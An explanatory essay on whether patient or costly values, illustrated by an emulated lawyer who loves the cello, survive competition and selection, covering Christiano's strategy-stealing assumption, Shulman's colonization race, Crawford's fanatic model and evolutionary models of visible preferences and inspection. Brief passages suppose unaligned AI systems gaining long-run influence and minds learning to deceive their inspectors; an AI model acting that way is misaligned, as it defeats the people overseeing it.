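Animals and organizations don't seem to gather resources for the sake of distant ideals. Christiano's explanation is that animals act on drives, such as hunger and fear, rather than working backward from an outcome they want. These drives lead them to survive and multiply without planning to. Selection has to shape the drives themselves, because animals have no long-range reasoning to compensate for a drive that hinders survival or reproduction. Similarly, he observed that organizations that value expansion for its own sake can expand aggressively, while others have trouble expanding as a means to an end without compromising their values.

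Poor copying of values also hinders selection. Children share their parents' values only loosely. A foundation meant to last for generations has to hire new staff, and its values drift back toward those of the people available to hire.

Emulation would solve the copying problem but not the planning problem. A faithful copy of Ines would have her self-control as well as her values, so if Ines could not give up the cello for fifty years in order to play it for the next five hundred, her copy couldn't either. Christiano's argument applies to agents who would make such a sacrifice, and he hoped that people would build organizations or machines of this kind. In an em economy, people might instead find a few humans who are already like this and make many copies of them. Selection would then act strongly on self-control, and a love of the cello could spread or fade depending on whether those few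 humans happened to have it.

When Christiano posted his essay on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that minds with stable, long-range goals might be too inefficient to survive competition from other kinds of minds. Christiano replied that a competitor who cannot reason about the future seems weak in the long run, and could win only by doing something irreversible, such as killing everyone else. That exception is large, because a short-sighted population that is ahead for a year could win permanently if a year is long enough to seize everything. Christiano also acknowledged that values might change in important ways during a transition to machine intelligence, which his argument had not addressed.

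### Eudaimonians and Locusts

In 2012, the researcher Carl Shulman put rough numbers on a similar argument. He imagined two neighboring civilizations that begin colonizing an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians like to turn star systems into large numbers of people with rich, happy lives. The Locusts care only about expanding as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they could expand at nearly full speed until they reached the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then start producing happy lives.

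The Eudaimonians' only unavoidable disadvantage is that their probes have to carry the plan. Both civilizations send out probes that build more probes wherever they land. Each probe needs an artificial intelligence, astronomical data and a vast technical library, which might together take up many exabytes. An instruction to produce welfare eventually, or just to obey orders that arrive later, might add a billionth to this. But data storage is a small part of a probe that also needs engines, fuel, shielding and factories, so the instruction might slow travel by only a trillionth. After a journey of 10 billion light-years at close to the speed of light, the Eudaimonians would arrive less than four days behind the Locusts. Shulman pointed out that random events such as meteorite impacts would matter far more than this delay.

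These figures are guesses, but the conclusion does not depend on their accuracy. If the slowdown were a millionth instead of a trillionth, the Eudaimonians would end up 10,000 light-years behind, still much less than the width of the Milky Way.

The conclusion depends on the race being finite. Under the compounding formula used earlier for ems, a handicap of a trillionth per round halves a group's relative size after about 693 billion rounds. Shulman made the same point about space. If unclaimed resources extended without limit and the two civilizations started 10 light-years apart, the Locusts would gain virtually everything after a trillion trillion light-years. In the actual universe, distant galaxies are receding and only those within some billions of light-years are reachable, so the race ends before the tiny handicap can add up to much. Shulman also expected mutation to have little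 effect, because computers can check copies for errors, as Bostrom noted for uploads.

A more serious problem is that the Locusts might gain speed by wasting resources. They might, for instance, take apart whole solar systems to build enormous rockets, which Hanson had called burning the cosmic commons. Shulman replied that the Eudaimonians would do this too at first, whenever a noticeable gain in speed would bring them more resources overall. The Eudaimonians could stop as the universe filled up and there were fewer places left to race toward.

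In his talk *Can goodness compete?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) described a case where imitation would require a much greater sacrifice. He imagined Locusts who burn each galaxy they reach to get to the next one 1% faster. Over 10 billion light-years, a 1% difference in speed produces a gap of 100 million light-years, ten billion times the gap in Shulman's example. The Eudaimonians could keep up only by burning the galaxies they had hoped to fill with people. Two civilizations that both wanted to use the galaxies would benefit from agreeing to slow down, but the Locusts would have no reason to agree because they have no other use for the resources.

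Nobody knows whether physics allows trading a galaxy for that much speed. One commenter on the talk thought there was perhaps an 80% chance that defenders would have the advantage in space, and so estimated that leaving Locusts unrestrained would lose about 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith was skeptical of people confident on this point. Even if defense is easy, it protects only the galaxies the Eudaimonians have already reached.

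### When the saving stops

Hanson commented on Shulman's post that the strategy could work for a civilization that controlled a large part of the initial frontier, but that it would take "a lot of foresight and self-control". Someone replied that self-control is easier to program into a probe than to find in a human being. That is a good answer for probes, but it doesn't apply to Ines or her copies, who are all human.

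Even an agent with perfect self-control has to start spending eventually to get what it wants. Suppose that two equally large groups double in every round, until one of them starts spending on concerts, which reduces its growth factor by a tenth, from 2 to 1.8. Twenty rounds later, it is only 12% as large as its rival. If it waits a hundred rounds before holding its first concert, the same decline just starts later. Waiting protects the group permanently only if, by the time it starts spending, growth has stopped or its rivals can no longer take what it owns.

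In the universe Shulman describes, growth eventually stops because there is nothing left to reach. One reader worried that settlers might then have to spend everything they had on defense. Someone replied that interstellar distances are large, so the settlers could at least use their resources quickly, even if they could not safely spread them over trillions of years.

An em economy may have no such end point. A lawyer at subsistence has nothing to save, and the owner of her hardware still faces competitors after the economy stops growing. A group that gives the future as much weight as the present can also keep postponing what it values. If waiting one more round doubles the number of concerts it can afford, it has a reason to wait, and it has the same reason in the next round. If growth never ends, the group never holds a concert, even though selection has not removed its love of music.

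In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) named the assumption that for any strategy an unaligned AI system could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much flexible influence. The computer engineer Wei Dai objected that people might be unable to understand a complex or subtle strategy, and so could not copy it. He also doubted that an equal share of influence would always be enough to get people most of what they really want. Some values also affect conduct long before anyone spends the resources they have gained.

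Carlsmith lists other ways in which the assumption can fail. Good people may refuse to lie or steal, have frail biological humans to protect, object to the suffering that a winning strategy requires, or take time to reflect while others press ahead. In most of these cases, people have values about how they pursue their goals as well as about where they end up. Ines's dream of a world full of music does not have to change the contracts she writes, so Christiano's argument covers it. The argument would not cover a refusal to write misleading clauses, because every client who wants such a clause would notice.

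### Does selection produce a direct wish for descendants?

The Eudaimonians pursue growth as a means to something else, and Hanson doubts that this would last. His essay *On Evolved Values* (2021) starts from the claim that evolution favors creatures that do whatever gives them more descendants in the long run. If it makes sense to describe such creatures as having beliefs and values, these should be roughly behaviorally equivalent to accurate beliefs and a wish for many descendants, meaning that they produce roughly the same conduct in every situation that arises. Humans have "a big mess of opaque habits and desires" that has led them to reproduce in the environments where their ancestors lived, rather than an explicit wish for descendants that guides everything they do.

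Hanson then predicts that, with enough further evolution, our descendants will know directly and abstractly that they simply value having more descendants. He calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows and applies it to artificial as well as biological descendants.

Behavioral equivalence does not support this last step, because selection cannot replace one set of values with another that produces the same conduct. Hanson makes his prediction for a separate reason. He thinks a simple, abstract goal would help creatures work out what to do in diverse and changing environments better than a collection of habits can. For example, a taste for sweet things may serve an ape in a forest about as well as a conscious wish for grandchildren. In a supermarket, the taste causes bad teeth, while the wish still leads to sensible choices. The two values are therefore equivalent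 only in environments like the forest, where they produce the same behavior.

If Hanson is right about changing environments, selection will favor creatures that plan from an abstract goal over creatures that rely on habit. This does not imply that the goal must be to have descendants. Christiano's altruist also plans from an abstract goal, which is that there be happy people later. Once she makes the extra inference that this requires her to have resources and successors now, she can follow the same plans as someone who wants descendants for their own sake.

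Hanson's prediction would still come true if the extra inference made the agent with the distant goal less competitive. She might give in to temptation and start spending too early. She might also pay to make sure that her successors share her goal, while a rival who cared less about his successors' values would save that money. Carlsmith mentions this saving, and he suspects that competition constantly pushes agents toward valuing useful things, such as power, for their own sake. These concerns are reasonable, but they are about differences in conduct, so they have to be weighed like any other competitive disadvantage. The disadvantage could be negligible for a probe with error-checked instructions, but it might be large for a human mind that has to keep resisting temptation for centuries.

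Hanson allowed for an exception in a comment added to the essay, where he wrote that there may be many possible equilibria and that in some of them, maximizing reproduction might also maximize something else people value. He thought such a situation might be hard to sustain. He also didn't think that changing the rules of competition would help. If a mob punishes people who break its norms, selection favors those who please the mob, and if a government decides who may reproduce, selection favors those who gain influence over the government. The only way out he could see was to stop evolution, which would take a strong government over the whole civilization. He expected such a civilization to rot slowly, and he didn't think stopping evolution was worth that.

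He also warned that an altruist who reduces her own long-run reproduction to build a useful bridge helps people today but leaves fewer bridge builders in the future. Christiano's patient altruist can accept this and put off building the bridge. But while she waits, she treats everyone around her much as a selfish person with the same plans would. Her altruism doesn't put her at a competitive disadvantage because nobody has benefited from it so far.

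### Patient people with other goals

Christiano's forecast also depends on which patient people prevail. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, divides people who care strongly about the far future into "aligned longtermists", who roughly share Christiano's values, and fanatics, who have very different ones. Everyone else is a "shorttermist". He models the three groups' shares of the population with the continuous-time equation given earlier. A group can grow by converting people as well as by reproducing.

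He starts with aligned longtermists at 1% of the population and gives them a 10% growth advantage over everyone else. He mistakenly states that they reach 5% within 7 steps. At 7 steps they have only about 2%, and they take about 17 steps to reach 5%. To do it in 7, they would need an advantage of roughly 25%. If a step is a decade, as in one of his examples, they reach 5% in about 170 years rather than 70.

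His figures for a group with a 50% advantage, 10% of the population after 5 steps and 60% after 10, follow from the continuous equation. But he defines the advantage as a 50% higher growth factor per step, which would give the group only about 37% after 10 steps. The group's share grows in either case, and given enough time, a constant advantage takes it toward 100%.

This is no longer true when Crawford adds a group of fanatics. They start at 0.2% of the population with a growth rate of 1.8, compared with 1.5 for aligned longtermists and 1 for shorttermists. His equation gives these shares:

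| Step | Aligned longtermists | Fanatics | Shorttermists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.2% | 98.8% |
| 5 | 10.0% | 9.0% | 81.0% |
| 10 | 17.6% | 70.7% | 11.7% |
| 15 | 5.2% | 94.5% | 0.3% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 98.8% | under 0.1% |

The aligned longtermists' share peaks at just over 20% after about 8 steps and then declines, although their growth rate never changes. At first, they grow much faster than average because almost everyone is a shorttermist. As the fanatics multiply, the average growth rate rises above the aligned group's rate of 1.5, and the group's share starts to fall. The first eight steps alone would appear to confirm Christiano's forecast.

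Crawford does not claim that fanatics will always grow faster, and he considers a permanent advantage implausible for either side. In another of his examples, aligned longtermists start at 5% of the population and grow at a steady rate of 1.5, while ten fanatical groups start at 9.5% each. The fanatical groups take turns growing at 2 and otherwise grow at 0.8, so one of them is growing faster than the aligned longtermists at every step. But each fanatical group averages only 0.92 over a full cycle, and after ten steps the aligned longtermists make up about 95% of the population. The long-run outcome depends on each group's average growth rate, which Crawford thinks nobody can predict with any confidence.

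Growth rates are inputs to Crawford's model, so it cannot show that fanatical goals cause faster growth. His reasons for expecting fanatics to grow quickly mostly concern their methods. Fanatics offer simple, emotionally compelling messages, use fear and urgency to mobilize people, and build strong group loyalty. A group with kinder goals could copy some of these methods but might have scruples about others. Crawford also expects aligned longtermists to hesitate before drastic action, because they take the size of the possible harm seriously and are unsure both what will happen and whether they would still endorse their values after more thought. A shorttermist who wants power now may feel no such hesitation, and the institutions he creates can outlast him. The people who care most about the future could therefore have less influence over it, even if they are the most patient savers.

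Forethought largely repeats Christiano's selection argument, including his points about saving and having children, and mainly adds limits to it. The patient values that win might be selfish or mistaken. Their slow growth advantage will also come too late to affect the most important decisions if people make those decisions soon and they last. Crawford's corrected figures make this limit more serious.

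Forethought also suggests that patient people might gain control of the future much faster through trade. Someone who mainly wants to enjoy things soon could sell her claim on distant galaxies to someone who doesn't mind waiting. The patient buyer would control more of the future right away, without outgrowing anyone. Traders who vanish from Blume and Easley's market lose their share in much the same way. But an em at subsistence would have almost nothing to offer in exchange.

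## Values that employers and partners can detect

A man selling his company needs a contract lawyer, and two candidates would draft the same agreement. Either would learn the sale price before the public does. One of them would sell that information if she were sure of getting away with it, though she has never had the chance. If the client finds this out, he hires the other candidate, and the one who would sell it loses the job because of a value that has never affected her work.

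Selection can therefore act on a value through what other people know about it. Robert Frank's *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987) models how tastes can spread because other people detect them. A blush can reveal a lie and embarrass the liar, but someone known to blush has a great advantage wherever people need trust. The model concerns bargains in which people must commit to something they will later want to abandon. For example, a seller and his lawyer both gain if she promises secrecy, but once she knows the price, she may do better by breaking her promise. If she has a conscience she cannot ignore, and he can see that she has one, he can trust her to keep it.

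### How good an inspection has to be

Suppose an employer wants to trust a worker with a task and inspects every applicant first. The task earns an honest worker 2 and a cheat 4. Honest workers always pass the inspection, but the employer catches and refuses each cheat with probability $q$. A cheat then earns $4(1-q)$ on average, so honest workers earn more when $q$ exceeds one half.

If $q$ is 0.6, cheats earn 1.6 on average. If workers multiply in proportion to what they earn, the ratio of cheats to honest workers falls by a fifth each round and halves in about three rounds. If $q$ is 0.4, cheats earn 2.4 on average and the ratio rises by a fifth each round. Only the inspection differs between the two cases.

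The threshold of one half depends on the other numbers. If a successful cheat earns 10, $q$ has to exceed 0.8. If a cheat can earn 1 elsewhere after an employer refuses her, her average is $4-3q$ and the threshold rises to two thirds. If honest workers fail the inspection a tenth of the time, they average 1.8 and the threshold is 0.55. Employers can also combine weak tests. If the tests fail independently, three that each catch a fifth of the cheats will together catch 49% of them, and four will catch 59%.

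Inspections cost money, and employers have less reason to pay for them when cheats are rare. Suppose each inspection costs 0.5 and catches 60% of cheats, and each cheat who gets the job costs the employer 10. Inspecting saves an average of 6 per cheat who applies, so it is worthwhile only while cheats make up more than about 8% of applicants. Below that level the employer stops inspecting, and the remaining cheats earn 4 again. Inspection might therefore keep dishonesty rare among human workers without eliminating it. Among ems, one inspection could cover a million identical copies, so inspecting would stay worthwhile until the share of cheats was close to zero.

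### Revenge, spite and generosity

Economists have studied such situations with the indirect evolutionary approach, in which people act on their preferences, but their material payoffs, such as money or offspring, determine who multiplies. A preference is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone has it, any small group with a different preference earns less. Alger and Weibull's 2018 survey, *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, credits an especially influential early model to Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari. In their 1992 paper, two players who know each other's preferences play a simple game, and a disposition to reciprocate is stable. Güth and Hartmut Kliemt later reached a similar result for trustworthiness that others can observe.

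Reciprocity includes revenge, and Güth (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, asked why people take it even when it is too late to prevent the damage. A dispute over a legal fee shows how being vengeful could be profitable. A client owes his lawyer 10 and considers holding back 4. Suing would recover the 4, but it would cost the lawyer 5 and the client another 6. A lawyer who cares only about money would not sue, so the client pays her 6. If the client knows that his lawyer would sue out of anger, he pays the full 10 and she never has to go to court.

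If clients cannot tell the two kinds of lawyer apart, they hold back the 4 whenever fewer than 40% of lawyers would sue. The angry lawyer then sues and ends up with 5, when letting the matter drop would have left her with 6. If more than 40% would sue, clients pay in full and both kinds of lawyer earn 10, so selection favors neither.

Visible preferences do not have to be admirable to succeed. Alger (2022), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, gives an example of two people who fish in the same lake, where each one's fishing reduces what the other gets for an hour of effort. A person who makes effort $x$ while the other makes effort $y$ earns

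$$\left(10-\tfrac{y}{2}\right)x-x^2.$$

Two self-interested people each choose an effort of 4 and earn 16. If one of them is instead spiteful, and counts each unit the other earns as a loss of half a unit to herself, she fishes harder than she would for the money alone.

| Pair | Efforts | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Two self-interested people | 4 and 4 | 16 and 16 |
| A spiteful person and a self-interested one who knows it | 4.52 and 3.87 | 16.02 and 14.98 |
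| A spiteful person and a self-interested one who does not know it | 4.50 and 4 | 15.75 and 15 |

Spite increases her profit only because the other person expects it and fishes less. If he doesn't know she is spiteful, he keeps his effort at 4, and she loses money by overfishing.

Among preferences that put a fixed weight on the other person's earnings, the stable weight in this game is −0.2. Once everyone has it, each person earns about 15.6, so visible preferences have made everyone slightly poorer. If the minus sign in the formula is changed to a plus, the game models a team instead of a lake, and one person's effort makes the other's more productive. The stable weight is then one third, and these mildly generous people earn 46.9 each, compared with 44.4 for a self-interested pair. Alger and Weibull found in their survey that in virtually every game where people know each other's preferences,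 some other preference can displace material self-interest.

### When nobody can see what others want

In a 2001 model by Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo, people meet at random in groups and cannot observe each other's preferences. Material self-interest then survives in a large population, because others do not change their behavior in response to newcomers' different goals. Alger notes that this result fails in many games when the population is small. Even a few newcomers then make the residents change their behavior, and the newcomers may benefit. Small numbers might matter among ems, despite the many copies. Hanson expects most wages to go to about a thousand "clans", each made up of all the copies of one human, and a handful of clans could dominate a trade.

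Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya (2007) compared several degrees of visibility of preferences in a model where people meet in random pairs and choose from a finite list of actions. If preferences are hidden, any stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium in material payoffs, meaning that neither person could earn more by changing only their own action. If preferences are fully visible, a stable outcome must be efficient, so a habit that leaves everyone worse off than necessary cannot last.

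A hunting example shows how visible preferences can affect earnings. Someone who hunts hares earns 1, two people who hunt a stag together earn 2 each, and someone who hunts a stag alone earns nothing. Suppose everyone hunts hares. If preferences are hidden, a newcomer who prefers stags will nearly always hunt them alone and earn nothing. If preferences are visible, newcomers can hunt hares with the existing hunters and stags with each other, so they never earn less than the existing hunters and sometimes earn more.

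Dekel and his coauthors found that inefficient habits of this kind can break down even if people see each other's preferences only rarely, but what they see has to be reliable. *A note on evolution of preferences* proves that if the signal people receive is almost uninformative, strict equilibria, in which anyone who deviates alone earns less, remain stable however often they receive it. Suppose 1% of people are stag hunters and a signal about any person is wrong 5% of the time. Only about 16% of the people it identifies as stag hunters really are, so hunting stag with one of them earns 0.32 on average instead of 1. For ems, this suggests that an occasional thorough reading of a mind could change which values last, while constant vague impressions might not.

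Cooperative values can also survive while hidden if people with the same values tend to meet. Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, dropped the assumption that everyone meets at random. They describe the matching by a number $\sigma$, which is in effect the chance that a member of a very rare type meets another of its own type because like meets like. It is 0 if people meet at random and 1 if they meet only their own type. The preference that resists newcomers is

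$$u(x,y)=(1-\kappa)\,\pi(x,y)+\kappa\,\pi(x,x),$$

where $\pi(x,y)$ is the material payoff from doing $x$ when the other person does $y$. The first part is self-interest. The second is the payoff a person would get if the other did the same as she does, which resembles Kant's test of whether one could will that everyone act in the same way. Alger and Weibull call $\kappa$ the degree of morality and prove that the stable degree equals $\sigma$.

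One example is a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators earn 5 each, two defectors earn 3 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 7 and leaves the cooperator with 2. People with a $\kappa$ of at most 1/4 never cooperate, those with a $\kappa$ of 1/2 cooperate two thirds of the time, and those with a $\kappa$ of at least 2/3 always cooperate. If $\sigma$ is 0.75, a rare defector meets a cooperator a quarter of the time and another defector the rest of the time. She averages 4 while the cooperators around her earn 5, even if nobody recognizes her as a defector.

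Ems would often work with people very like themselves. Hanson expects firms to copy whole teams together and ems to trust their clans more than people now trust their families. If Ines worked only with her own copies, $\sigma$ would be close to 1, and her willingness to cooperate could persist without inspection. But $\sigma$ would be lower in the mixed teams he also expects, which combine people with different information and ways of thinking.

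In all of these models, the researcher decides how people meet. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) argues that the approach is incomplete until preferences also influence who pairs with whom. Adding that influence brings the models closer to hiring, where an employer can avoid a worker whose values he dislikes.

As in the market models, people who behave alike earn the same, so Alger and Weibull can prove stability only against people who behave differently. Their theorem therefore doesn't show that selection would eliminate a hidden love of Bach that leaves behavior unchanged.

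### What an employer could learn about an em

Human employers rely on interviews and references. An employer of ems could test them in simulations, read parts of their minds and study what earlier copies did. Hanson expects ems to agree to occasional simulations that they cannot distinguish from reality at the time. An employer could use one to offer Ines a bribe and see whether she takes it. Ems in unusual situations would then suspect a test, and Hanson thinks this would make them especially loyal and reliable there.

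The possibility of being tested weakens selection for honesty as a motive. If Ines turns down every bribe because any of them might be a test, her employer is as well off as if she had a conscience. The two motives produce different conduct only when she is sure that nobody is testing her, and a simulation she recognizes won't reveal what she would do then. *Preferences for Truth-telling*, which combines data from 90 experimental studies, found that people lie surprisingly little. Its further experiments suggest that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest. An inspection that workers know about may not separate these wishes, even though the wish to be seen as honest gives them less reason to be honest in private.

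Mind-reading might help employers and partners detect values. Hanson suggests that one em could read another's surface thoughts by putting matching areas of their brains into matching states. Surface thoughts might reveal a plan to steal, but perhaps not a weakness that has never led to one. The record of earlier copies would help reveal such weaknesses, since Hanson expects ems to keep recordings of their lives and reliable histories of their copying. If a thousand earlier copies of Ines had access to secret prices and none sold them, that is far stronger evidence about the next copy than a reference is about a human stranger. The evidence is weaker if she has since had different experiences.

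Workers might also learn to deceive their inspectors. Alger describes a model by Yuval Heller and Erik Mohlin in which preferences evolve together with the ability to deceive others about them. In the inspection example, a lineage of cheats that learned to pass the test would lower $q$ for all its copies at once and could spread widely before employers improved the test.

Reliable inspection could help people who love play as well as threaten them. Bostrom considered a general war over resources in which agents use mind-scanning and control over their own motivation to commit permanently to an alliance. Rival coalitions would bargain for the support of anyone still unattached, including agents who keep their hobbies. If some of these hobbyists joined the winning side, their allies could not abandon them afterward, and they might be secure forever. Without a way to verify such commitments,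 stronger partners could accept their help and then seize their property.

### Would anyone screen for a love of Bach?

Employers have reason to look for values that affect their returns. They would want to know whether Ines keeps secrets, whether she would sabotage a client she despised, and whether a copy of her made for an hour's work would agree to end when the hour was up. Her love of Bach does not affect those returns, so an employer would gain nothing by paying to detect it.

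The employer might learn about it for free while checking Ines's honesty, but ems have ways to prevent this. Hanson describes a "safe" in which two ems place temporary copies of themselves that can discuss anything but send back only a yes or a no. Ines's copy could reveal everything to the employer's copy, and he would learn only whether to trust her. Police could similarly send copies to search private records and report only violations.

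A harmless taste can count against its holder if it predicts something harmful. Suppose 10% of lawyers who love Bach would cheat, compared with 5% of other lawyers, and each cheat costs an employer 10. An employer who cannot test for honesty would expect to lose 0.5 more on a Bach lover and might refuse to hire any of them, including the 90% who are honest. Better information about honesty protects harmless tastes by reducing this difference. With a test that catches 60% of cheats, the difference among lawyers who pass falls to about 0.2. A long record for each clan would reduce it further, because the employer could judge Ines by what her own copies had done rather than by other people who share her taste.

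A taste could also spread because it helps partners recognize each other. If the stag hunters all happened to love Bach, they could use the music to find each other and earn more. But anyone could learn to fake the taste, and it would stop being a useful signal once hare hunters did. Ems could check each other's copying histories instead. An employer might also dislike Bach lovers for no practical reason, as Becker's employers disliked group B, and he would pay for that dislike in the same way.

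### Play and art as costly signals

Ines's two hours a day at the cello are a different matter, because they take time that could be used for something else. Bostrom considered whether such activities might survive because they use up time and resources. People danced, joked and made art long before modern wealth, and other animals put on extravagant displays too. One explanation is that these displays are hard to fake, so they show qualities that others can't observe directly, such as health, intelligence or resources. Only a fit peacock can grow and carry an enormous tail, so peahens that prefer large tails get fit mates. If future minds also needed to prove their qualities, play might give them an advantage. Bostrom hoped the same might be true even of consciousness.

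Suppose employers pay an extra 2 units to lawyers they believe to be gifted, and that learning a difficult cello suite takes effort equivalent to 1 unit of pay for a gifted lawyer and 3 for any other lawyer. Gifted lawyers gain 1 by learning the suite and the others would lose 1, so employers can rely on a performance as evidence that a lawyer is gifted, even if they care nothing for music. Music survives in this case because it takes effort to learn. If everyone could learn the suite with equally little effort, a performance would not help employers identify gifted lawyers.

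Bostrom gave three reasons for doubt. One is that many natural displays serve to attract mates, which uploads don't need because they reproduce by copying. Hanson expects uploads to go on wanting romance, so some courtship displays might continue, but they would no longer determine who has descendants.

Bostrom also expected advanced minds to have cheaper ways to prove their qualities. Professional lenders already rely more on bank statements than on designer suits and Rolex watches, and an auditing firm might one day examine a mind directly. In the example above, an audit that cost 0.1 would leave the gifted lawyer with a gain of 1.9 instead of 1. She would no longer have a professional reason to practice the cello, and a rival who skipped it would have more to spend on copies. Such audits would protect a private taste for Bach but remove one of the economic reasons to perform his music.

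He still had a doubt, because a costly display need not have any value in itself. At potlatch ceremonies, rival chiefs of the Kwakiutl, a people of the American Northwest, publicly destroyed large amounts of wealth. Gang violence and expensive fashions can also serve as signals. Even if future minds go on making costly displays, those displays might have little beauty or value.

Hanson expects ems to show off less than people do now, because they will be poorer and know each other better. But he thinks clans will pay for some young ems to do impressive things, so that many older copies can brag about them. A clan could then use one brilliant cellist to advertise a million contract lawyers, who would not need to spend time playing.

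## What leisure and private tastes cost an emulated worker

An em uses hardware, energy and cooling whether she is drafting a contract, playing the cello or sleeping. The cost of most things she might want therefore depends on how much running time they take.

Suppose it costs one unit to run Ines for one subjective hour, meaning an hour as she experiences it. If she works 12 hours a day, as Hanson estimates, she must earn 2 units per working hour to cover the cost of running her for all 24. If she spends two of those working hours playing the cello, she must earn the same 24 units in ten hours, which requires 2.4 units an hour, or 20% more.

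Ines's 12-hour workday already leaves her four hours of leisure if she sleeps for eight. A rival who sleeps as long but works the other 16 hours needs only 1.5 units an hour. A reader of Hanson's blog asked why ems would have any leisure at all. One possible answer is that nobody worth copying would accept a 16-hour day. Another is that longer hours make people less productive. If the rival's average hour is a quarter less productive than Ines's, his advantage disappears.

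Wages might leave some room for leisure. Hanson puts em wages within a factor of four of hardware costs once companies have scanned 1,000 people who can compete for jobs and found 1,000 useful ways to adjust em minds. At the top of that range, an em could work one day in four and still pay her bills. But she can't keep such a wage if someone equally good will do the job for less.

How much Ines can spend on music therefore depends on her cost advantage over the next-best lawyer. If her clan can supply contracts for 100 units and its closest rival supplies the same contracts for 110, clients will pay her almost 110, and she can spend almost 10 on music without losing them. Like Goldberg's owner, she stays in business but has less to invest in growth.

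### Rest that raises output

Some of the time Ines spends away from her desk makes her better at drafting. Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex review of *The Age of Em* quotes Hanson's figures that mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1% a minute and rest restores it by about 1% a minute. At those rates, Ines loses about 6% after an hour of drafting and needs about six minutes to recover. Breaks then take up about one eleventh of her time, close to Hanson's figure of a tenth of the workday.

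These breaks add much more output than they take away. If performance falls in a straight line, a lawyer who drafts for 12 hours without stopping finishes at 28% of her best and averages 64%. With six minutes off after each hour, she averages 97% while working and 88% when the breaks are counted. A rival who skipped the breaks would produce about 27% less, so selection would favor the lawyer who rests.

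Human workers may need more rest than this. The psychologist Anders Ericsson, quoted in How We Get To Next's *The Way We Work*, says that top performers can concentrate fully for only about four hours a day, often in hour-long sessions with breaks of 15 to 20 minutes. Such breaks take up 20% to 25% of the time, more than twice Hanson's share, and four hours is a third of his working day. The same article describes a 2009 study in which people who worked 55 hours a week did worse on some mental tasks than people who worked 40. The study compared different people, so it doesn't establish how longer hours would affect any one of them. Babson Thought & Action also reports that fatigue makes people less productive as their hours increase.

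In *Caplan on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson cites a precedent for long hours. He notes that men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, or roughly six 12-hour days. But most of those men did manual work, and a person who can plow for 12 hours may not be able to draft contracts for that long.

When people rest also matters. UVA Darden describes Baucells and Zhao's model of fatigue for jobs in which a person must either work at full effort or stop. In the model, the best schedule starts and ends the day with work and puts the breaks in between. Working hard at the end of the day makes sense because the worker is about to rest anyway, and a short-lived spur never has to recover.

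Hanson expects many spurs to last about an hour, roughly as long as people can now work between breaks. By his fatigue figures, a spur who drafts for an hour and then ends averages 97%, compared with 88% for a lawyer who stops to recover. The spur would keep some advantage even if she worked for nearly four hours. Copying can therefore eliminate even rest that raises output, because an employer can replace a tired worker with a fresh copy of her. In Alexander's example, a surgeon gets one full night of sleep before the hospital copies her. When she tires, she finishes the operation, and the hospital deletes her and starts the rested copy again.

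Hanson estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, which fits simple arithmetic. A worker who runs for only the 12 working hours of the day costs half as much as one who runs for all 24, and if the longer-lived worker could manage only eight good hours, the spur would cost a third as much. But the employer loses whatever the spur learned, and Hanson noted in a comment at Econlib that workers in many jobs gradually learn useful things about customers, tools and suppliers. If spurs cost half as much, an em who keeps running is worth the expense only if what she remembers makes her twice as productive per hour. Ines might be that much more productive during a six-month negotiation in which she knows why the other side rejected clause 14, but probably not when filling in a standard lease.

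For short tasks, wanting to go on existing afterward is one of the most expensive desires an em can have. In 1994, Hanson predicted that evolution would favor uploads who think of ending as not much worse than being too drunk to remember a party. If that attitude halved the cost of a job, it would spread much faster than any taste in music.

### One vacation for a thousand workers

Alexander also described how copying could reduce the working time lost to leisure. In his example, one original spends every day on vacation. Each morning, her company makes a thousand copies of her, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of constant vacation, yet 99.9% of the company's ems are working at any given moment.

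A 24-hour shift is probably too long, since by Hanson's fatigue figures a copy who never rested would be useless after about 17 hours. But a company could run 6,000 copies for four hours each, which takes the same running time as 1,000 copies for 24 hours each.

Leisure uses about 0.1% of this company's running time. A rival whose workers did just as well without vacations would still have a small advantage. If vacations reduce the company's growth factor by 0.1% in each round, the ratio of its size to its rival's falls to about 97% of its starting value after the 35 rounds of a two-year em era. After 500 rounds, it falls to $0.999^{500}$, or about 61%. With a million copies for each original, leisure would take about a millionth of the running time.

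The vacation might even be profitable. Alexander supposes that copies who remember a wonderful life will cheerfully work a full day, and a 0.1% increase in output would cover the cost. Hanson's 1994 essay lists "leisure", along with new copies and new skills, among the investments a successful line of uploads might make. He expected uploads to give up only the "frills" that don't contribute proportionally to long-term productivity. By that test, they could keep a vacation for the original but would give up two hours of cello for every copy.

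But the copies only remember leisure. For each day the original spends at the beach, her copies work a thousand days, and none of them gets any time off. A company that needs only the memory could, as Alexander notes, give the original a single vacation, save the state of her brain and start every later copy from there. Leisure would then cost the company almost nothing, because nobody would have any after that first vacation. The company might keep the original running so that she could learn about new clients and laws, but she could do this in a classroom. Every copy of Ines would still love the cello and remember playing it, but would never get to play.

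In another of Alexander's suggestions, the worker takes the vacation herself. Her employer runs her a thousand times faster for a subjective week, and she is back at work ten minutes later. Hanson expects the cost of running an em to be roughly proportional to her speed, probably from a millionth of human speed to at least a million times human speed. The vacation would therefore use a thousand times the hardware for a thousandth of the time, and cost about as much as a week at ordinary speed.

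The hardware for Ines's two hours at the cello costs 2 units at any speed, but running her faster during those hours saves calendar time, which can be worthwhile if clients or colleagues are waiting. If the economy doubles every three weeks and interest rates keep pace, a fee that arrives a week late is worth about 21% less. Hanson expects leisure to run faster than work.

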